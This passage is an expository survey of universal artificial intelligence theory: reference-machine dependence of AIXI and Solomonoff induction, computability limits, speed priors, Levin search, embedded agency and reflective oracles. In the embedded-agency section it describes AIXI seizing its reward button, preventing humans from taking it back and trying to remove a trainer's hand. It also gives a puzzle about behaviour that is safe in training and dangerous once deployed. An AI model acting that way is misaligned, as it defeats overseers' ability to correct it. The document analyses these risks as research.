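Before this paper, one argument for AIXI was that it is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that every policy has this property, even one that always does nothing, so it is no reason to prefer AIXI. For any policy and any challenger that behaves differently, there is a history after which the two choose different actions. Some computable environment reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes the first policy's action and 0 forever if it takes any other. The challenger does worse in that environment, so it doesn't do at least as well as the first policy in every environment.

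The other argument was that AIXI has the highest possible score on Shane Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, which averages a policy's value over all computable environments using universal weights. That score also depends on the machine. For any version of AIXI, there is a second machine on which it scores close to 0 while some other policy scores close to 1. The second machine puts nearly all its weight on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to maximum reward forever.

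*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) predicted that very powerful agents such as AIXI would score well on any machine, assuming they could train on sample environments before the test. In Leike and Hutter's example, an agent could learn from sample runs to avoid the bad first action, but an agent deployed once in the real world has no such training.

Extra exploration is a partial remedy. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp is a variant of AIXI that sometimes acts only to learn, and its average shortfall from the best possible value goes to zero on any reference machine. But Leike and Hutter point out that it must sometimes take actions it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can also meet this standard by entering a trap, where rewards are low forever and the best available policy is easy to find. Both features are unacceptable in a system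 that could do permanent damage.

All of these are existence proofs. Leike and Hutter describe the machines as unnatural, and nobody would build one by accident in that exact form. On a plain machine, "departing from π brings permanent punishment" and "departing from π brings permanent reward" take programs of nearly the same length, so neither should dominate the agent's choices. Still, the proofs rule out a guarantee that covers every universal machine, so a designer needs a reason to trust a particular one.

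### Looking for a natural machine

The most appealing reason for choosing a machine would be that mathematics singles it out. Müller looked for such a reason by treating a machine as more unnatural the harder it is for other machines to emulate. In his example, the odd machine can emulate the ordinary one with a single bit, but the ordinary one needs about a million bits to emulate the odd one. After a universal machine reads one random bit, it behaves on all later input like some machine, possibly a different one. With more random bits, it moves from machine to machine in a random walk. If the walk settled into stable long-run frequencies, it would reach easily emulated machines often and contrived ones rarely. These frequencies would give each machine a weight that didn't depend on the starting point, and a weighted average over all machines would replace the arbitrary choice of one.

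The walk doesn't settle, and in the long run the frequency of every individual computer falls to zero. Müller shows this by constructing an endless series of universal computers. The i-th computer reads i bits, then becomes an ordinary computer if they are all zeros and the next computer in the series otherwise. The chance of all zeros halves at each stage, so a walk that enters at the start of the series has about a 0.29 probability of never leaving it. Müller compares the series to a computer virus, since each member mostly emulates a slightly altered copy of itself.

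Some smaller sets of computers do have stable frequencies, but someone has to choose the set. Müller argues that no method can avoid this kind of choice. For example, a description of an arrangement of gas particles in a box could list positions or velocities first, and could use many number formats. Switching between encodings only renames the outputs. If one set of computers qualifies as natural, the same set with its outputs renamed qualifies equally well, yet it gives different complexities to the same arrangements. The argument is convincing against any purely mathematical criterion. One could still appeal to physics, for instance by preferring machines that are easy to build, but that choice already relies on knowledge about the world.

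A self-improving agent would therefore inherit its designers' data formats along with their reference machine. Engineers could detect the effect by giving the agent the same observations in two formats. If its predictions differ noticeably, it hasn't yet seen enough data to outweigh the encoding. A later version that redesigns its own sensors or memory would unintentionally change the format too, which could alter its predictions in the same way.

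### Choosing a short machine

A more modest idea is to pick a very small machine, which would leave little room for hidden bias. But counting states and transitions measures a machine's size only if we have already chosen to describe computers as Turing machines. Leike and Hutter consider requiring that the chosen machine and some reference machine each have a short interpreter on the other, but they reject this because it only moves the choice to the reference machine.

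The test would also let through machines with simple dogmas, though it would exclude those with complicated ones. With ε at 0.01, the dogmatic machine can run the ordinary one with an interpreter of about seven bits. The interpreter that lets the ordinary machine run the dogmatic one has to describe the ordinary machine, the policy π and the number ε. A simple π, such as "do nothing", adds very little to its length. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), describes another bad machine, which underlies what the thesis calls the Gödel prior and can run the ordinary machine with no extra bits.

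*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* turns the Legg–Hutter measure into a test that a computer can run, which required choosing a reference machine. The paper considers machines that resemble the real world, including a moderately complex one with three-dimensional space and elementary physics built in, but uses a very simple machine for its first tests. According to the paper, the choice should matter most for agents of limited ability, which includes any self-improving agent at the start. With a very simple machine, such an agent would begin with few assumptions about the physical world and would have to learn about it from data. If that machine were a bad choice, the agent would be slow to learn things that people find obvious, and this would be visible early.

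### Starting from a large body of data

Rathmanner and Hutter suggest putting a large body of prior knowledge, in the extreme case all of science, in front of the data. The combined sequence is then long from the start, so the choice of machine hardly affects what the agent predicts next.

In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) develop a related proposal, in which the reference machine has a second, read-only tape. The tape contains all the information available to the designer, such as a snapshot of the World Wide Web, which they call a vantage point. A short program can look up a long text or an interpreter on the tape, so a hypothesis is simple if it is easy to reach from what the designer already has. They prove that, up to a constant, a rival can beat the resulting predictor in log loss only to the extent that the rival's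 code contains information about the data that the tape lacks. If the tape already contains an interpreter for a more suitable machine, starting with the wrong machine lengthens programs only by a pointer to that interpreter. People would still have to agree on a basic machine, but Ebtekar and colleagues think its details would matter little.

The two proposals differ in how they treat the past. A predictor that has read a long run of zeros as its own history becomes almost certain that the next bit is 0. If the same zeros are on the reference tape and prediction starts afresh, the probability of a 1 never falls below a fixed positive level, however long the run is. Starting afresh protects against a change of circumstances, but the bound on extra loss applies again at every restart. With a constant of 200 bits, a thousand successive versions of an agent could lose 200,000 bits, compared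 with 200 for one continuous learner. Each restart would also bring back some of the machine's original biases.

Under either proposal, the agent inherits the content of the collection, including its gaps. A large collection is not necessarily useful. Ebtekar and colleagues mention Borges's Library of Babel, which holds every possible book but is useless as a source because directions to a particular book would be as long as its text. Their theorem covers log loss and does not extend to agents that must commit to one action. A library would not correct a dogmatic prior either. Reading it while following π leaves the weights of ν and ξ unchanged, since both environments give the books the same probability.

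They also describe a problem that no collection of past examples can solve, adapted from a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Suppose some condition holds throughout an AI's training and fails once people start to use it. Define "saferous" as safe while the condition holds and dangerous afterwards. Every training example of safe behaviour is then also an example of saferous behaviour. Only the prior can favour "safe", and it will only if the reference machine, together with its stored data, gives "safe" a shorter description than "saferous". The effects of choosing a bad reference machine would stay hidden throughout training and appear when the condition failed.

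### Solomonoff's defence of subjectivity

Solomonoff came to regard the free choice of machine as an advantage. In *Algorithmic Probability*, he calls subjectivity a desirable feature of the theory because the statistician's experience enters through that choice. *Extending Universal Intelligence Models with Formal Notion of Representation* (2013) adds the practical point that a well-chosen machine builds in prior information and reduces the training data an agent needs. In the earlier example, the agent needs about 200 fewer one-bit observations if the machine shortens the description of a true hypothesis by 200 bits, and about 200 more if it shortens the description of a false rival by the same amount.

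This describes most accurately what the designer is doing, but it gives up on a prior that requires no knowledge of what the agent will face. Solomonoff's approach works well for a statistician who understands the subject and can start again with another machine. The designers of a self-improving agent know least about the situations its later versions will meet, and they may not get a second attempt. Some people would go further and reject any arbitrary parameter in a system that may become superintelligent.

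Under this approach the agent inherits its designers' beliefs, including the mistaken ones. If it regularly observes the thing a mistaken belief is about, the belief leads to poor predictions and the agent corrects it using the data. But a mistaken belief about an action the agent never takes produces no prediction errors, and the agent would see no reason to replace the prior that contains it.

Designers could look for such mistakes from outside the agent by computing the same decision under several reference machines, each with the same stored data. If the results agree, the evidence has probably determined the decision. If they differ about an irreversible action, the decision depends on the choice of machine, and the agent should not take the action on its own authority. This check would reveal a dogma present in only one of the machines, which the agent's record of successful predictions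 could never do. It would miss a mistake that all the machines shared, and such a mistake is quite possible if the same people chose them.

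## Making the prior computable

Choosing a reference machine fixes M's value for every string, but no program can calculate those values. More computing power would not help, because every prediction program fails on some pattern that another program can produce. The designer has to replace M with something weaker, and needs to know how much computation the replacement needs and which of M's guarantees it keeps.

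### Why no program is a universal predictor

Putnam published the central argument in 1963 as a criticism of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who was looking for formal rules of induction. Putnam asked that such rules eventually detect every computable pattern, and also that a program be able to carry them out. Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no predictor meets both conditions. Take any predictor p that is a program, and build a sequence as follows:

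1. Run p on the sequence so far to get its probabilities for the next bit.
2. Write down the bit with the lower probability, or a 0 if the two are equal.
3. Go back to step 1.

These steps form a program, so the sequence is computable. But p never gives the actual bit a probability above 1/2, so its log loss is at least one bit per prediction. A predictor that runs the three steps has zero loss, and the gap between its total loss and p's grows without limit. M's total loss would stay within a fixed number of bits of that predictor's.

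The pattern can be simple. After n draws with k ones, the learner from the urn example that treats every count as equally likely gives the next draw a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) of being a 1. This probability starts at 1/2, so the first bit is a 0. It then falls to 1/3, so the next bit is a 1, which brings it back to 1/2. The sequence is 010101…, and the learner never gets better at predicting it.

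If p is a more sophisticated predictor, the program for this sequence contains a copy of p and a few extra instructions. If p is a million bits long, M loses about a million bits on the sequence in total, while p loses at least one bit on every observation. Producing the sequence takes little more computing than running p, so a rival with a copy of the agent's code and similar hardware could produce it.

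The proof uses no unproved assumption about how long computations take. It allows p any amount of time, so it would still hold if someone found a faster algorithm or refuted a conjecture that some problem is hard to solve quickly. Catt and Hutter (2020), in *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction*, cite a related result of Solomonoff's that any predictor satisfying the squared-error bound must be uncomputable, so a designer who makes the predictor computable loses that guarantee.

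### How close a program can get

A number is computable if a program can approximate it to any requested precision and then stop. It is lower semicomputable if a program can approach it from below with estimates that never decrease, even if it cannot compute how far each estimate is from the number. M(x) is lower semicomputable because a program can run all other programs in parallel and add each one's weight to a running total when it prints x, so the total is always a lower bound on M(x).

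Predictions are harder, because they depend on the ratio of two such totals. Suppose the programs found so far that continue the data with a 1 have a combined weight of 3/64, and those that continue it with a 0 have a combined weight of 1/64. The estimated probability of a 1 is 75 per cent. If a 4-bit program that has been running for a long time then prints the data followed by a 0, its weight of 4/64 lowers the estimate to 37.5 per cent. Another program found later could raise it again. M's predictions are therefore only limit-computable. According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), an ordinary computer can't approach anything above this level without a halting oracle.

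Sterkenburg proves that no program can compute guaranteed minimums that rise toward M's predictions. Suppose one could. A second program could then use it to build a sequence, writing 1s until the first program certifies that M gives another 1 a probability above 1/2. This must happen because M learns the all-1s sequence. The second program then writes a 0 and repeats the process forever. The resulting sequence is computable, so M's predictions should converge on it. But M gives a 1 more than half the probability just before each of the infinitely many 0s, which is a contradiction.

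If a designer stops the search at some point, the only margin of error that is always safe is the total weight of the programs that are still running and have not yet contradicted the data, since any of them might still print x. This total doesn't shrink to zero, because some programs run forever without printing anything and no procedure can identify all of them. It is also far too wide to use. After a thousand bits of data, M(x) might be around 2^−300, while a single undecided 20-bit program has a weight of 2^−20, enough to reverse any prediction.

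AIXI is further from computable than the prior M. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that AIXI in its original form, with an infinite future, is not even limit-computable. One cause is that two actions may have exactly the same value, and estimates that keep getting closer together never establish that the values are equal. The agent can avoid this problem by accepting any action whose value is within a small margin ε of the best, and the margin can shrink towards zero over time.

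The other cause is that AIXI's original formula counts only rewards in histories that continue forever. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and the world then ends, while another gives a reward of 0.01 and the world continues forever with no further rewards. The original AIXI chooses the second action. Leike and Hutter redefine the value so that every reward counts, which corrects this choice and makes the agent easier to approximate.

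| Quantity | How close a program can get |
|---|---|
| M(x), the prior probability of a string | Guesses that rise towards the true value |
| M's probability for the next bit | Guesses that eventually settle |
| AIXI's best action, original definition | Not even that, on some reference machines |
| An action within ε of the best, revised definition | Guesses that eventually settle |

No version of AIXI is computable on any reference machine. If a program could calculate AIXI's actions, a computable environment could run that program, give no reward while the agent followed its output, and give a reward of 1 at every step after the first departure. AIXI would come to expect almost no reward from following the program. But this environment would match everything AIXI had observed, so its weight would never fall below its initial value, and neither would the expected value of departing. AIXI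 would eventually depart, which contradicts the assumption that the program calculates its actions.

### Deciding when to stop

Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent must be at least limit-computable to guide practical research. Such an agent has an anytime algorithm, which gives a provisional answer whenever someone stops it. Sterkenburg replies that somebody has to decide when to stop. If a program decides, the stopping rule and the calculation together form a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no program can decide, no machine can follow the rule.

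Self-improvement does not remove this limit. Suppose an agent starts with a small computing budget, and each later version has better code and a thousand times more computing power. The original program and the incoming data determine every later version and its predictions, so the whole line of versions is one computable predictor, and some computable sequence defeats all of it. If engineers help with the rewrites, the same holds for the agent and the engineers together, provided that human reasoning is computable. A new version can repair its predecessor's failure by running the predecessor and learning the sequence that defeats it, but some other sequence will defeat the new version.

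### Levin search and AIXItl

Leonid Levin's universal search (1973) is the basic method for finding short programs. It works on any problem where a computer can check a proposed solution, such as finding a program that reproduces the data so far. As Özkural (2013) describes in *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability*, the search starts with a total time budget and gives each program a share equal to its weight, so a program of n bits gets 2^−n of the budget. If no program succeeds, the search doubles the budget and tries again.

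A solution of n bits that runs for T steps gets enough time once the budget reaches T × 2^n. Özkural puts the total time at no more than twice that. For a 20-bit solution that runs for 1,000 steps, that limit is about two billion steps, or a few seconds on a laptop. Each further bit doubles the time. A 400-bit solution would take around 10^120 times its own running time, which Özkural calls impossible in the observed universe.

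AIXItl, Hutter's time-bounded version of AIXI, chooses actions by exhaustive search. The designer sets a maximum program length l and a maximum number of steps t. In every cycle, the agent runs every program of up to l bits for up to t steps and takes the action that the best program outputs. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* calls this a "best vote" method, in contrast to one that averages over the programs.

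AIXItl compares the programs by the reward each one estimates it will earn, and some would overestimate it. The agent therefore admits only programs that have a formal proof, at most m bits long, that their estimates are valid. According to *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, the agent searches for these proofs once, which takes on the order of m² × 2^m steps, and each cycle then takes on the order of 2^l × t steps.

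With programs of up to 100 bits and a million steps for each, one decision takes about 10^36 steps. A computer performing 10^18 steps a second would need about 40 billion years. Even then, the programs would be very short, since 100 bits is only about twelve characters of text. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes the ideal as an agent that needs only t steps per cycle and is at least as intelligent as every other agent with that limit. But such an agent may not exist, just as no computable predictor dominates all the others. AIXItl avoids this problem by using far more time than the programs it has to match.

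### Penalising slow programs

Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior gives less weight to programs that take a long time to run. The universal prior M has no such penalty, and no computable time limit is long enough to find all the programs that contribute to M(x). *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* postulates that the total probability of all strings that take more than t steps to compute should be proportional to 1/t.

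A random procedure called GUESS draws from this prior. It tosses a coin until heads comes up, sets a budget of 2^i steps, where i is the number of tosses, and starts a universal machine. Whenever the machine needs another program bit, GUESS tosses the coin to supply it and halves the budget. Doubling the running time therefore halves the probability. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) proposes a variant that penalizes program length less. The table compares the weights, up to constant factors, for a short, slow program and a longer, faster one.

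| Prior | Weight of an n-bit program that runs for T steps | 20 bits, 2^30 steps | 30 bits, 2^10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 2^−n | 2^−20 | 2^−30 |
| Schmidhuber's speed prior | 2^−2n / T | 2^−70 | 2^−70 |
| Filan and colleagues' variant | 2^−n / T | 2^−50 | 2^−40 |

If both programs fit the data, M gives the short one about 1,000 times as much weight as the fast one, the variant does the reverse, and Schmidhuber's prior weights them about equally. Schmidhuber also applies his prior to physics and infers that radioactive decay must follow a hidden pattern, so a penalty on computation might give an agent false beliefs.

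Filan and colleagues proved the first loss bounds for predictors based on speed priors. Suppose a program can calculate the true probabilities, to within a constant factor, in polynomial time (its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the data). Then the variant's expected extra loss over n observations is at most of the order of √(n log n). If the process is also deterministic, the number of errors grows no faster than log n. M has a fixed limit on its errors in that case, whereas the variant's bound keeps rising with n. Schmidhuber's original prior does as well as the variant on deterministic sequences, but whether it does so when chance is involved is an open question.

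In the worst case, computing Schmidhuber's prior takes exponential time in the length of the data, and computing the variant takes doubly exponential time. If a polynomial-time program produces the data, the time falls to polynomial for Schmidhuber's prior and exponential for the variant. The polynomial time includes a constant factor of about 2^(2n) for an n-bit program, so learning a 400-bit program would still take around 2^800 times as long as running it.

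Neither prior is computable in polynomial time in general, and the proof is another form of Putnam's argument. If either prior were, the sequence that defeats it would be a polynomial-time pattern, but by its loss bound, it would learn all such patterns. Filan and colleagues note that, as with M, a predictor that succeeds on every pattern in one of these classes can't itself belong to the class. A designer can therefore have a predictor that is universal for polynomial-time patterns, but it will need more than polynomial time. Filan and colleagues contrast this with an earlier method by Vladimir Vovk, which runs in polynomial time but covers only patterns within limits on program length and running time that someone must set by hand beforehand.

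### Solomonoff's plan for a machine that learns to search

In Levin search, the time needed to find a solution is its running time divided by its weight, and the weights don't have to stay at 2^−n. Solomonoff himself proposed shortening the search by giving the machine a series of problems and updating the weights after each solution, so that programs that reuse pieces of old solutions are found sooner. Özkural calculates that if two solutions share h bits of information, finding one can make the search for the other up to 2^h times faster. That is a best case, because it leaves out the time needed to update the weights and recall the old solution.

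Özkural tested the idea on six simple problems in which the system had to find a function written in the programming language Scheme. With updates, it solved all six in 245 seconds, compared with 7,150 seconds without them. On one problem, raising a number to the fourth power, it reused code for squaring a number and found the answer 272 times faster, a speed-up equivalent to shortening the program by about eight bits. By the same arithmetic, a 400-bit solution could be within reach if earlier work supplied 370 of its bits, because the search would have to cover only the remaining 30 bits, or about a billion possibilities.

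In 2002, Solomonoff described a general design called Alpha, which would eventually take on any optimisation problem with a time limit. One of those problems could be improving its own search. Özkural counts Alpha among the most elegant designs for a self-improving AI. It is more practical than AIXItl because it doesn't start from nothing at every decision.

Updating makes the weights depend on the training problems and their order, both of which the designers choose. A solution unlike those seen in training may lose weight and become harder to find. Designers could limit this damage by reserving, say, 1 per cent of the weight for the original distribution at every update. The search would then never take more than about a hundred times as long as with the original weights. The updated distribution is still computable, so there will always be some computable pattern that it fails to predict.

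### What more computing power buys

In an exhaustive search, doubling the computer's speed adds one bit to the longest program it can find in a given time. A machine a million times faster gains only about 20 bits. More memory lets the agent keep more candidates and old solutions, but it doesn't reduce the number of programs to try. The eight-bit saving from reusing one small piece of code suggests that, over a few rewrites, a self-improving agent would probably gain more from better search weights than from better hardware.

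Quantum computers would help somewhat more. Catt and Hutter study a simplified speed prior that considers only programs of the same length as the data. For n bits of data, an ordinary computer needs on the order of n^4 × 2^n steps, and a method called quantum counting reduces this to n^4 × 2^(n/2). For 100 bits, the number of steps falls from about 10^38 to about 10^23. This is still far too slow for Yudkowsky's webcam, which delivers four billion bits a second. Catt and Hutter also describe a quantum algorithm that appears to be exponentially faster, but the probabilities it estimates can be so small that the repetitions needed to measure them cancel the advantage.

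They conjecture, but could not prove, that computing the simplified prior is as hard as a large class of counting problems, and so they suspect that no quantum algorithm gives an exponential speed-up in general. A self-improving AI might still find much faster methods for some of these searches. The proofs that the two speed priors are not computable in polynomial time and that M is uncomputable do not depend on any conjecture.

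### Neth's dilemma

The standard reply to machine dependence is that different universal priors converge as data accumulate, and the standard reply to uncomputability is that programs can approximate M. Neth argues that these replies conflict, because the approximations need not converge.

The convergence theorem requires two priors to agree about which outcomes have zero probability. Universal priors meet this condition because each dominates the other. Two computable approximations may not meet it, because each must give zero probability to the infinite sequence that Putnam's construction produces for it, and the other may give that sequence a positive probability.

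For example, suppose two approximations have different time limits and the data come from a pseudorandom generator, a program whose output looks like coin tosses. The generator is slightly too slow for the shorter limit but just fast enough for the longer one. The approximation with the shorter limit continues to give every bit a probability of 1/2, while the other soon predicts each bit with near certainty, and more shared data doesn't bring them into agreement. Neth cites a more general theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart. If one prior gives a positive probability to something that another rules out, it must also give a positive probability to the two moving towards maximal disagreement as both are updated on the same evidence.

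If designers required all acceptable approximations to rule out the same sequences, they would exclude some computable patterns from the start, and a universal prior was supposed to make such assumptions unnecessary. The dilemma is less serious for someone choosing among a handful of approximations, who can run them all and average their predictions. By dominance, an equal mixture of eight approximations has a total log loss at most three bits higher than that of the best one on any data. This guarantee does not extend to the agent's choice of actions.

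Sterkenburg questions whether approximating M is a meaningful goal, although Solomonoff called algorithmic probability a "gold standard" for induction. For any prediction program, however poor, someone can choose a universal machine and finite limits that make the program count as an approximation of M. The advice to approximate M therefore excludes no prediction program, and every finite approximation lacks the universal reliability that made M attractive. Sterkenburg recommends instead studying the assumptions built into each learning algorithm, including those of the neural networks that some researchers describe as approximations of Solomonoff induction.

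This is a convincing objection to treating a method's resemblance to M as evidence that the method is reliable, but it does not count against approximations with their own guarantees. A designer can use the bounds for speed priors to determine which patterns a predictor will learn and how much computation it needs, whether or not M is the ideal.

The best reply to Neth is that the agent's prior is M itself, and the approximations are only tools for estimating it, as the digits on a calculator are an estimate of the square root of two. Neth doubts that a physical agent can have an uncomputable prior, since it can represent and act on only a computable one. Neth is right about the agent's behaviour, because the agent's code determines what it predicts and does, and describing its prior as M doesn't change the code.

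How the agent treats its current approximation of M matters when it considers an upgrade. If it treats the approximation as its actual beliefs, it will see no reason to compute a more accurate one, just as an agent that uses M sees no reason to replace M. If it treats the approximation as an estimate of M, it can expect more computing to improve the estimate. Designers of a self-improving agent therefore have a reason to prefer the second attitude, although it does not restore convergence. To judge the value of another hour of computing, the agent would also need probabilities for the results of calculations it hasn't finished. M can't supply these because its definition treats the output of every program as already known.

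## Letting the agent reason about itself

An agent that rewrites its own code has to predict what it will do after the rewrite, so some of its hypotheses must include the agent itself. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, describes two of the difficulties: the agent's models have to fit inside the world they describe, and the agent has to treat itself as a physical system whose parts can change and work against each other. Solomonoff induction has a more basic problem. Its hypotheses are programs, and no program can carry out the induction, so no hypothesis can exactly describe an agent that uses it.

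### Why the inductor is missing from its own hypotheses

The mixture M covers every world a program can generate, including programs that toss coins. If a world contains an agent that acts on M's predictions, some events in it depend on quantities no program can compute. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* concludes that such a world is outside M's hypothesis class, so the guarantee that M learns the truth doesn't apply to it. Dai's adversary, which always does the opposite of what M predicts, needs only M and a rule for choosing bits, so an agent that uses M could behave the same way.

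Limiting the computation doesn't help. With the limits used earlier, AIXItl considers only programs that answer within a million steps, but AIXItl itself takes about 10^36 steps to make one decision. None of those programs could simulate a machine like AIXItl. Raising the limit on steps makes AIXItl slower by the same factor, so the programs it considers still couldn't simulate it.

The difficulty is not specific to M. Suppose a device could correctly predict the output of any program, and programs could consult it. Someone could then write this contrary program:

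1. Obtain a copy of its own source code, which a theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene makes possible.
2. Ask the device whether this code will output 0 or 1.
3. Output the other bit.

Any answer the device gives is wrong. Putnam's argument against computable predictors uses the same construction, but in his argument the program that contradicts the prediction is part of the environment. Here that program can be the agent itself, or a successor that reads the agent's forecast before acting.

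*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses the game of Matching Pennies as an example. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If both players are deterministic programs with each other's source code, they can't both predict correctly, because whichever one is due to lose would switch. If each tries to simulate the other, neither simulation ever finishes. A halting oracle doesn't solve the problem either, because it lets a player predict ordinary programs but not an opponent that also has a halting oracle.

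### The line between the agent and the world

In a series of LessWrong posts in 2013 and 2014, Rob Bensinger developed an objection to AIXI that Yudkowsky had also made. AIXI and the world exchange only actions and observations, and the process that chooses the actions is always part of the agent, never part of the world. Bensinger argued that because of this separation, AIXI has no concept of its own death, cares only about its inputs, and doesn't understand self-improvement.

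The first symptom is usually illustrated with an anvil falling on the agent's computer. Bensinger argued that AIXI would not expect this to end its thinking, because it has no hypothesis in which its choices depend on a breakable object. A commenter replied that AIXI does have hypotheses in which its observations end, since some programs run forever without printing anything more. This is correct, but AIXI also needs a reason to connect that ending with the anvil. If "observations stop when the anvil lands" takes 20 more bits to describe than "observations continue", AIXI gives it about a millionth of the weight. AIXI can't correct this from experience, because the two hypotheses make different predictions only after the anvil lands, when AIXI has already been destroyed.

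Several commenters thought that AIXI could learn from smaller injuries. One imagined an AIXI running on machines in several places, which learns that it can no longer see or act in a place once the machine there is destroyed. Others pointed out that people also learn caution from pain, and that small children survive only because adults watch them. Trainers could punish AIXI each time it approached a cliff, and it would probably generalise well to other cliffs. Bensinger replied that AIXI might still expect a large reward at the bottom, since small punishments near the edge are weak evidence about what lies below. It might also notice that a trainer's hand on a button causes the punishments, and try to remove the hand.

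The second symptom comes from the reward signal. AIXI maximises a reward it receives as input, so its best plan may be to seize the reward button and stop anyone from taking it back. One commenter suggested defining the agent's goals over its model of the world instead. The agent could then find itself in that model and value its own survival as a means to its goals. This would remove the incentive to tamper with the input, but designers would have to specify the goals in terms of a model the agent hasn't built yet.

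Dai's updateless decision theory was another proposed answer. An agent treats its decision as the output of an algorithm, looks for everything in the world that depends on that output, and chooses the output with the best consequences. An anvil would then be bad because it destroys things the agent's future decisions could affect. Yudkowsky considered this only part of a solution because it doesn't explain how an agent recognises its own algorithm in a physical world or how it should adapt when it gains a new sensor.

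The third symptom matters most for a self-improving agent. Suppose a rewrite would save electricity worth 0.01 in reward but make all the agent's later choices random. AIXI's formula assumes the agent will take the best action at every later step, so on the simplest hypotheses the rewrite looks 0.01 better than leaving the code alone. AIXI would also assign no value to an upgrade that improves its choices, because it already assumes they will be perfect.

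One reply suggests that AIXI could find a computer whose outputs always match its own, and alter it so that one unimportant output differs. If the robot arm then follows the computer instead of AIXI's choice, AIXI gains evidence that the world responds to the computer, and could predict that scrambling it would have bad results. Another commenter, who had discussed the anvil with Hutter, reported a similar view, that the agent would model its body, except perhaps the part that produces its actions, by watching itself through its camera. One of the AIXI researchers who read Bensinger's draft called it good philosophy, but of interest only once AIXI reached a certain level of intelligence.

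These replies show that an agent can behave sensibly even if its design draws a line between itself and the world. Wyeth (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, looked for a solid formal proof that AIXI can't work as an embedded agent and found none. Wyeth then worked on the question with Hutter and got both positive and negative results. But an agent can learn from experience only if the damage is small enough to survive and correct, and a rewrite may ruin its judgement without any smaller damage to warn it first. Bensinger thought that an agent with this line in its design would have to remove it before making much progress on other improvements, and that it would be safer to start without one.

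### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein and colleagues found a way for programs to consult predictions about themselves without contradiction. They call the device that supplies these predictions a reflective oracle. A program may toss coins and may ask the oracle questions of the form "Is the probability that program A outputs 1 greater than p?" Program A may use the same oracle, and may even be the program that asks. For programs that always finish, the oracle follows three rules:

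| True probability that A outputs 1 | Oracle's answer |
|---|---|
| Greater than p | Always yes |
| Less than p | Always no |
| Exactly p | Yes or no, at random if necessary |

The third rule handles the contrary program. This program queries the oracle on whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. Either constant answer would be wrong, since the program would always output 0 if the oracle always answered yes, and always output 1 if it always answered no. But if the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, so the probability equals the threshold and the rule allows a random answer. If the threshold were 0.7 instead, the oracle would have to answer yes 30 per cent of the time.

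The oracle thus gives the program's correct probability but not its next output. An agent can find any such probability by repeated halving, asking first about 1/2, then about 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. Ten questions narrow it to within about a thousandth.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that one oracle can answer every question consistently, even though its answers affect how programs behave and that behaviour determines which answers are correct. They consider all possible tables of answer probabilities, each of which determines how every program behaves. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one table is correct for the behaviour it produces. The proof doesn't provide a method for finding such a table.

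An agent can also use the oracle to choose an action. Suppose action 0 has an expected utility of 0.8 and action 1 has 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability (0.6 − 0.8 + 1)/2 = 0.4 and asks the oracle whether that probability is greater than 1/2. The oracle answers no, so the agent takes action 0. The agent doesn't have to simulate the world step by step, so it avoids an endless loop even if the world contains other agents doing the same thing. In Matching Pennies, two such agents each play heads half the time. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

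### Reflective versions of Solomonoff induction and AIXI

Fallenstein and colleagues left a reflective form of Solomonoff induction to later work, which Benja Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor took up the same year. In their version, the hypotheses are programs with access to the oracle. The mixture over these hypotheses is itself such a program, so it belongs to its own hypothesis class. It keeps M's log-loss bound, which now applies to every hypothesis in this larger class. The class includes all computable worlds, as well as worlds in which agents use the mixture to make decisions.

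Programs that never finish complicate this. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.3, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must divide the missing 0.2 between the two outputs, so the probability it assigns to 1 can be anything from 0.5 to 0.7. The mixture includes this division, which has nothing to do with simplicity. The loss guarantee still holds, but the prior now depends on the choice of oracle as well as on the reference machine.

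In 2016, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved that some reflective oracles are limit-computable. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extends the proof to agents with more than two possible actions or observations. With such an oracle, the reflective predictor is no further from computable than M's predictions. The oracle also solves the original AIXI's problem with ties, because the agent asks it which of two actions is better and can accept either answer if they have equal value.

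### The grain of truth

The 2016 paper by Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein mainly addressed a problem in game theory. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who meet repeatedly and update their beliefs about one another by Bayes' rule. They showed that play approaches a Nash equilibrium if each player's beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give positive probability to the strategies the others really use. Designers of such players need a class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

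Adding a missing strategy to one player's hypotheses can leave the other player's hypotheses incomplete. Suppose player B's hypotheses omit player A's best strategy. Adding it changes B's beliefs, which may change B's best strategy to one missing from A's hypotheses. Adding that one changes A's best strategy again. The same problem arises when an agent and its successor each try to predict the other. Small hypothesis classes can avoid it. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, one such class contains only strategies that cooperate until a chosen round or until someone defects, and defect from then on. But a player limited to these hypotheses could not learn that an opponent will return to cooperating after a defection.

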